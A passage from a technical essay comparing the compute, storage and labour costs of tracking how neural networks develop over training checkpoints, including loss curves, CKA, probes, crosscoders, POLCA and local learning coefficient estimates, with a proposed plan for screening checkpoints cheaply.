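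Researchers could run that test on modular addition with little compute. They could choose a threshold on one set of runs, then monitor new runs, including some trained on random answers, without looking at test accuracy. At every checkpoint, they would use each method to predict whether the network will generalise within, say, the next 1,000 updates. They would then score the methods by counting correct warnings, missed transitions and false alarms. Because researchers already know the addition circuit, a good score would be only a first step towards finding mechanisms that nobody expects.

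## What does each method cost?

Researchers can run every method at every checkpoint of a network trained on modular addition, but analysing a language model's checkpoints can take far more compute than training the model. The compute goes to forward passes, which calculate the network's outputs, and backward passes, which calculate how the loss changes with each weight. The methods also take disk space and people's time.

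*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) estimates training compute with a common rule of six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By the usual breakdown, the forward pass takes two of these and the backward pass takes four. Training on a sequence therefore takes about three times as much compute as running the network on it.

The loads in the table are examples, mostly from published experiments, and not minimum requirements.

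| Method | Forward passes at each checkpoint | Backward passes through the network | What to keep on disk | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token loss curves | 1 million tokens | None | One number per token | Reading the groups of tokens |
| Trajectory PCA | 512 sequences | None | The outputs | Choosing inputs, checking bends |
| CKA | 2,048 inputs | None | One layer's activations | Choosing inputs and baselines |
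| Probe | All labelled inputs | None | Activations, until the probe is fitted | Labels and control labels |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | None to train it; some to measure each feature's effect on a task | Weights of the chosen checkpoints | Labelling features |
| POLCA | 5,000 tokens, plus the Hessian calculation | One per token, plus the Hessian calculation | Weights at short intervals, and the directions | Labelling clusters |
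| LLC | 400,000 sequences | 400,000 sequences | Weights | Tuning the sampler, explaining the changes |

### The bill for the LLC

To estimate the LLC of their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with 100 sequences per step. Each estimate therefore required a forward and a backward pass on 20 × 200 × 100 = 400,000 sequences. That is 8% of the 5 million sequences processed in the whole training run, which took 50,000 steps of 100 sequences.

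Estimating the LLC across all checkpoints took around 200 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, while training took around 6. Hoogland and colleagues don't say how many checkpoints the 200 hours cover. They saved 5,000 but used every tenth for most of their analysis. If each estimate takes 8% as long as training, 500 estimates would take about 240 hours and 5,000 would take 2,400, so the 200 hours probably cover every tenth checkpoint. Estimating the LLC for the one-layer model took around 125 hours.

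The repeats with other seeds used fewer chains, which cut the time needed to estimate the LLC curve to about 2 hours per training run on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. Training each of these models took about 1.5 TPU-hours.

The regression transformer required up to 72 CPU-hours per training run, for 190 checkpoints. Its chains were much longer. Each checkpoint used 10 chains of 5,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step, for a total of 51 million sequences, compared with 128 million in all of training. This was feasible because the model has only about 50,000 parameters and its sequences are very short.

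Trajectory PCA is at the other extreme. Carroll and colleagues ran 512 sequences through each checkpoint, forward only. If we apply both loads to the same network, with sequences of the same length, and count a backward pass as two forward passes, the LLC estimate costs

$$\frac{400{,}000\times3}{512}\approx2{,}300$$

times as much. This leaves out the time to load the weights and to run the PCA, neither of which would change the picture much.

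Narrower versions of the LLC multiply the computing time. The two-layer model has 16 attention heads, so computing a separate curve for each head could take up to 16 times as long at the same settings. Freezing the other weights avoids some of the backward pass, but the network must still process every sequence.

### Tuning the sampler

The running times also leave out the search for settings that work. Hoogland and colleagues tried a grid of values for the sampler's three settings. Five values of each would mean 125 estimates. If each took as much computation as the language model's full estimates, the search would use as much as ten training runs before producing the first point on the curve. Tuning with fewer chains would be sensible and would reduce this.

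Settings don't carry over well from one experiment to another. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the settings for five experiments, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 and between 400 and 2,000 steps. Someone also has to inspect the chains. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that preconditioning makes the tuning easier, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses it for its transformer language models. Preconditioning takes some extra memory because the sampler stores one more number for every weight.

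Hoogland and colleagues saved compute by reusing the loss from each gradient step as a sample of the expected loss, which avoids a second forward pass. They also found that batch size had a negligible effect on the estimates in the regression model over the range they tried. Smaller batches might therefore be enough for other networks, but this would need checking for each one.

### Saving losses or saving weights

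At 2 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 GB, so 1,000 checkpoints take up 3 TB. Storing the losses on a million validation tokens, at 4 bytes each, takes 4 MB per checkpoint, or 4 GB for all 1,000.

Recording these losses also takes little compute. Running a million tokens through each of 1,000 checkpoints takes a billion tokens of forward passes. If the model trains on 300 billion tokens, as the main model of Wang and colleagues did, this adds about 0.1% to the training compute. The training loop can record the losses at each checkpoint and then discard that checkpoint's weights.

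A log of losses is useful only for questions that its tokens happen to cover. If a researcher notices a drop at step 40,000 and suspects a copying mechanism, she'd want to run the checkpoints on random repeated sequences, look at the attention weights and remove some heads. If nobody saved the checkpoints, she would have to train the model again. In principle, she could also run probes and crosscoders or estimate the LLC during training, but she would have to choose the labels, the layer or the sampling settings beforehand.

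Some controls require saving even more. To resume training exactly from a checkpoint, researchers need the optimiser's state as well as the weights. A common setup with Adam stores a 4-byte copy of each weight and two more 4-byte numbers per weight, which raises the total from 2 to 14 bytes per weight. For the same model, 1,000 resumable checkpoints would take 21 TB. A reasonable compromise is to log losses often, save weights less often, and save the full state at only a few points.

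Forward passes can also take significant compute. Wang and colleagues tracked the losses of a billion candidate tokens to choose training data. At 100 checkpoints, that would mean forward passes on 100 billion tokens, which take as much compute as training on 33 billion. For a related method that fits curves to whole texts, they point out that the fitting is done only once and later runs on the same data can reuse it.

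The same study reports 133 A100 GPU-days for its work on training steps and 1,178 for its more than 110 training runs. These figures cover the training itself, so analysing token losses on an existing set of checkpoints would take much less compute.

### CKA and output paths

CKA needs few passes, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, and 1,000 checkpoints already form 499,500 pairs. The network doesn't have to run again for each pair, because each comparison is a short calculation on two stored tables of dot products between the inputs' activations. With 2,048 inputs, the table for one layer at one checkpoint takes about 17 MB, so 1,000 checkpoints take about 17 GB per layer.

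Carroll and colleagues stored even smaller outputs. Each checkpoint produced 8,192 numbers, or 33 KB, and all the checkpoints of all 24 models would fit in less than 2 GB. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the logits at 8,192 positions take 1.6 GB per checkpoint, more than half the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights. This is a practical reason to track the losses on the correct tokens instead.

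### Probes, crosscoders and POLCA

Fitting a linear probe is quick, but probing every layer of a 16-layer model at 100 checkpoints takes 1,600 probes for one property, or 3,200 if each has a control task. A single forward pass produces the activations for all 16 layers, so probing more layers doesn't require more forward passes.

Producing labels is often the larger part of the work. Researchers can reuse labels for fixed inputs at every checkpoint, as in the AlphaZero study, but the Sokoban agent had to play its own levels at each checkpoint to produce new labels.

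A crosscoder has to learn a dictionary first. *Crosscoding Through Time* gives a rough estimate of 6 hours on one A100 for two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, and 12 hours for three. The paper reports training each crosscoder on about 400 million tokens and using three random seeds. Storing the activations for that many tokens would take 1.6 TB per checkpoint for a single layer, so computing them as needed makes more sense.

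The dictionary grows with the number of checkpoints, because each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder. A dictionary with 16,384 features for two checkpoints, each with 2,048 activations, requires about 134 million weights. The largest dictionary that Ge and colleagues trained on 32 checkpoints of a 160-million-parameter model would have about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the model. People then have to label the features. For the multilingual model in *Crosscoding Through Time*, the researchers needed help to verify the labels for Hindi.

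POLCA's main requirements are the Hessian directions and closely spaced checkpoints, which Kangaslahti and colleagues name as the two obstacles to using it on larger models. For the 9-million-parameter addition model, the full Hessian would have 81 trillion entries and fill 324 TB. They avoid building it by computing only its products with chosen vectors. Each product takes about as much compute as two gradients. Finding one eigenvector takes many such products, and they found a new one every 200 steps.

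They also measured the credits of 5,000 tokens every 20 steps, at 500 points in training. At one backward pass per token, that makes 2.5 million backward passes. Measuring less often would avoid most of these, but it would leave fewer points for clustering and make the approximation to the change in loss less accurate. Storing 50 directions for a model with 1.5 billion parameters would also take 150 GB at 2 bytes per weight, more than an 80 GB A100 can hold.

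Kangaslahti and colleagues think directions that take less compute to find could replace the Hessian directions with little loss of cluster quality. But random directions revealed hardly any hidden breakthroughs, so whether a researcher can use less compute depends on what they want to find.

### Larger models

The compute needed for a pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. With the same 400,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, an LLC estimate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model requires about $3.7\times10^{18}$ operations. This would take 8.2 hours on an A100 that sustains 125 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. The forward passes for 512 sequences would take 13 seconds.

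Each LLC estimate takes a smaller share of training compute, though. Those 400,000 sequences contain 410 million tokens, or 0.14% of a 300-billion-token training run, compared with 8% for the small language model. Estimates at 1,000 checkpoints would still take 1.4 times as much compute as training.

This assumes that 20 chains of 200 steps would still be enough, which nobody has shown. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on networks with at most about 100 million parameters, and a larger model may need smaller steps and therefore longer chains. According to *Crosscoding Through Time*, crosscoders will probably also be harder to train beyond 7 billion parameters when there are many checkpoints to compare, though processing each checkpoint separately might help.

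### Cheap measures first, then the LLC

One way to save compute is to run the faster measures on every checkpoint and estimate the LLC only near the steps they flag. For the small language model, running 512 sequences through 500 checkpoints would take about 6 minutes of GPU time. If this flags five steps and we estimate the LLC at ten checkpoints around each, the 50 estimates would take 24 GPU-hours, instead of 240 for all 500 checkpoints. The tuning would take as much compute as before.

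*Crosscoding Through Time* already works this way, with a different second step. The researchers used accuracy and the similarity of activations to choose four checkpoints, then used crosscoders to compare three pairs and one triplet of them. Training the crosscoders for these comparisons would take about 30 GPU-hours per seed, while training one on every neighbouring pair of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take about 920. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions may depend on which checkpoints they chose. Using two measures helped, because the activations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off.

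The plan will miss any change that doesn't show up in the low-compute measures. For example, screening with the ordinary loss curve would probably miss the collapse of the normalisation weights in the regression transformer. That may not matter much to someone looking for new mechanisms, but the same screening could also miss a mechanism that forms while the loss is flat.

The windows also have to start early enough. In the small language model, the LLC began to fall before the bump in the loss, so estimates centred narrowly on the bump could miss the start of the fall. Ten neighbouring estimates aren't enough to tell whether a small dip is unusual, because that depends on how much the curve varies elsewhere.

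Running a single chain at each of the 500 checkpoints is a serious alternative. It would take about 12 GPU-hours, half as much as the 50 full estimates, and would leave no gaps in the curve. The sampling error would be about 4.5 times as large, since averaging 20 independent chains reduces it by a factor of √20. That may be acceptable for detecting a large rise or fall, but not for deciding whether the curve has a brief plateau.

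I think the best plan combines the two. Running one chain at every fifth checkpoint would add only 2.4 GPU-hours to the 24 and would show the overall shape of the curve. The researcher should also make full estimates in a few randomly chosen windows that none of the screening measures flagged. Otherwise, the researcher can use the LLC to confirm or reject the flagged steps but won't know how many changes the screening missed.
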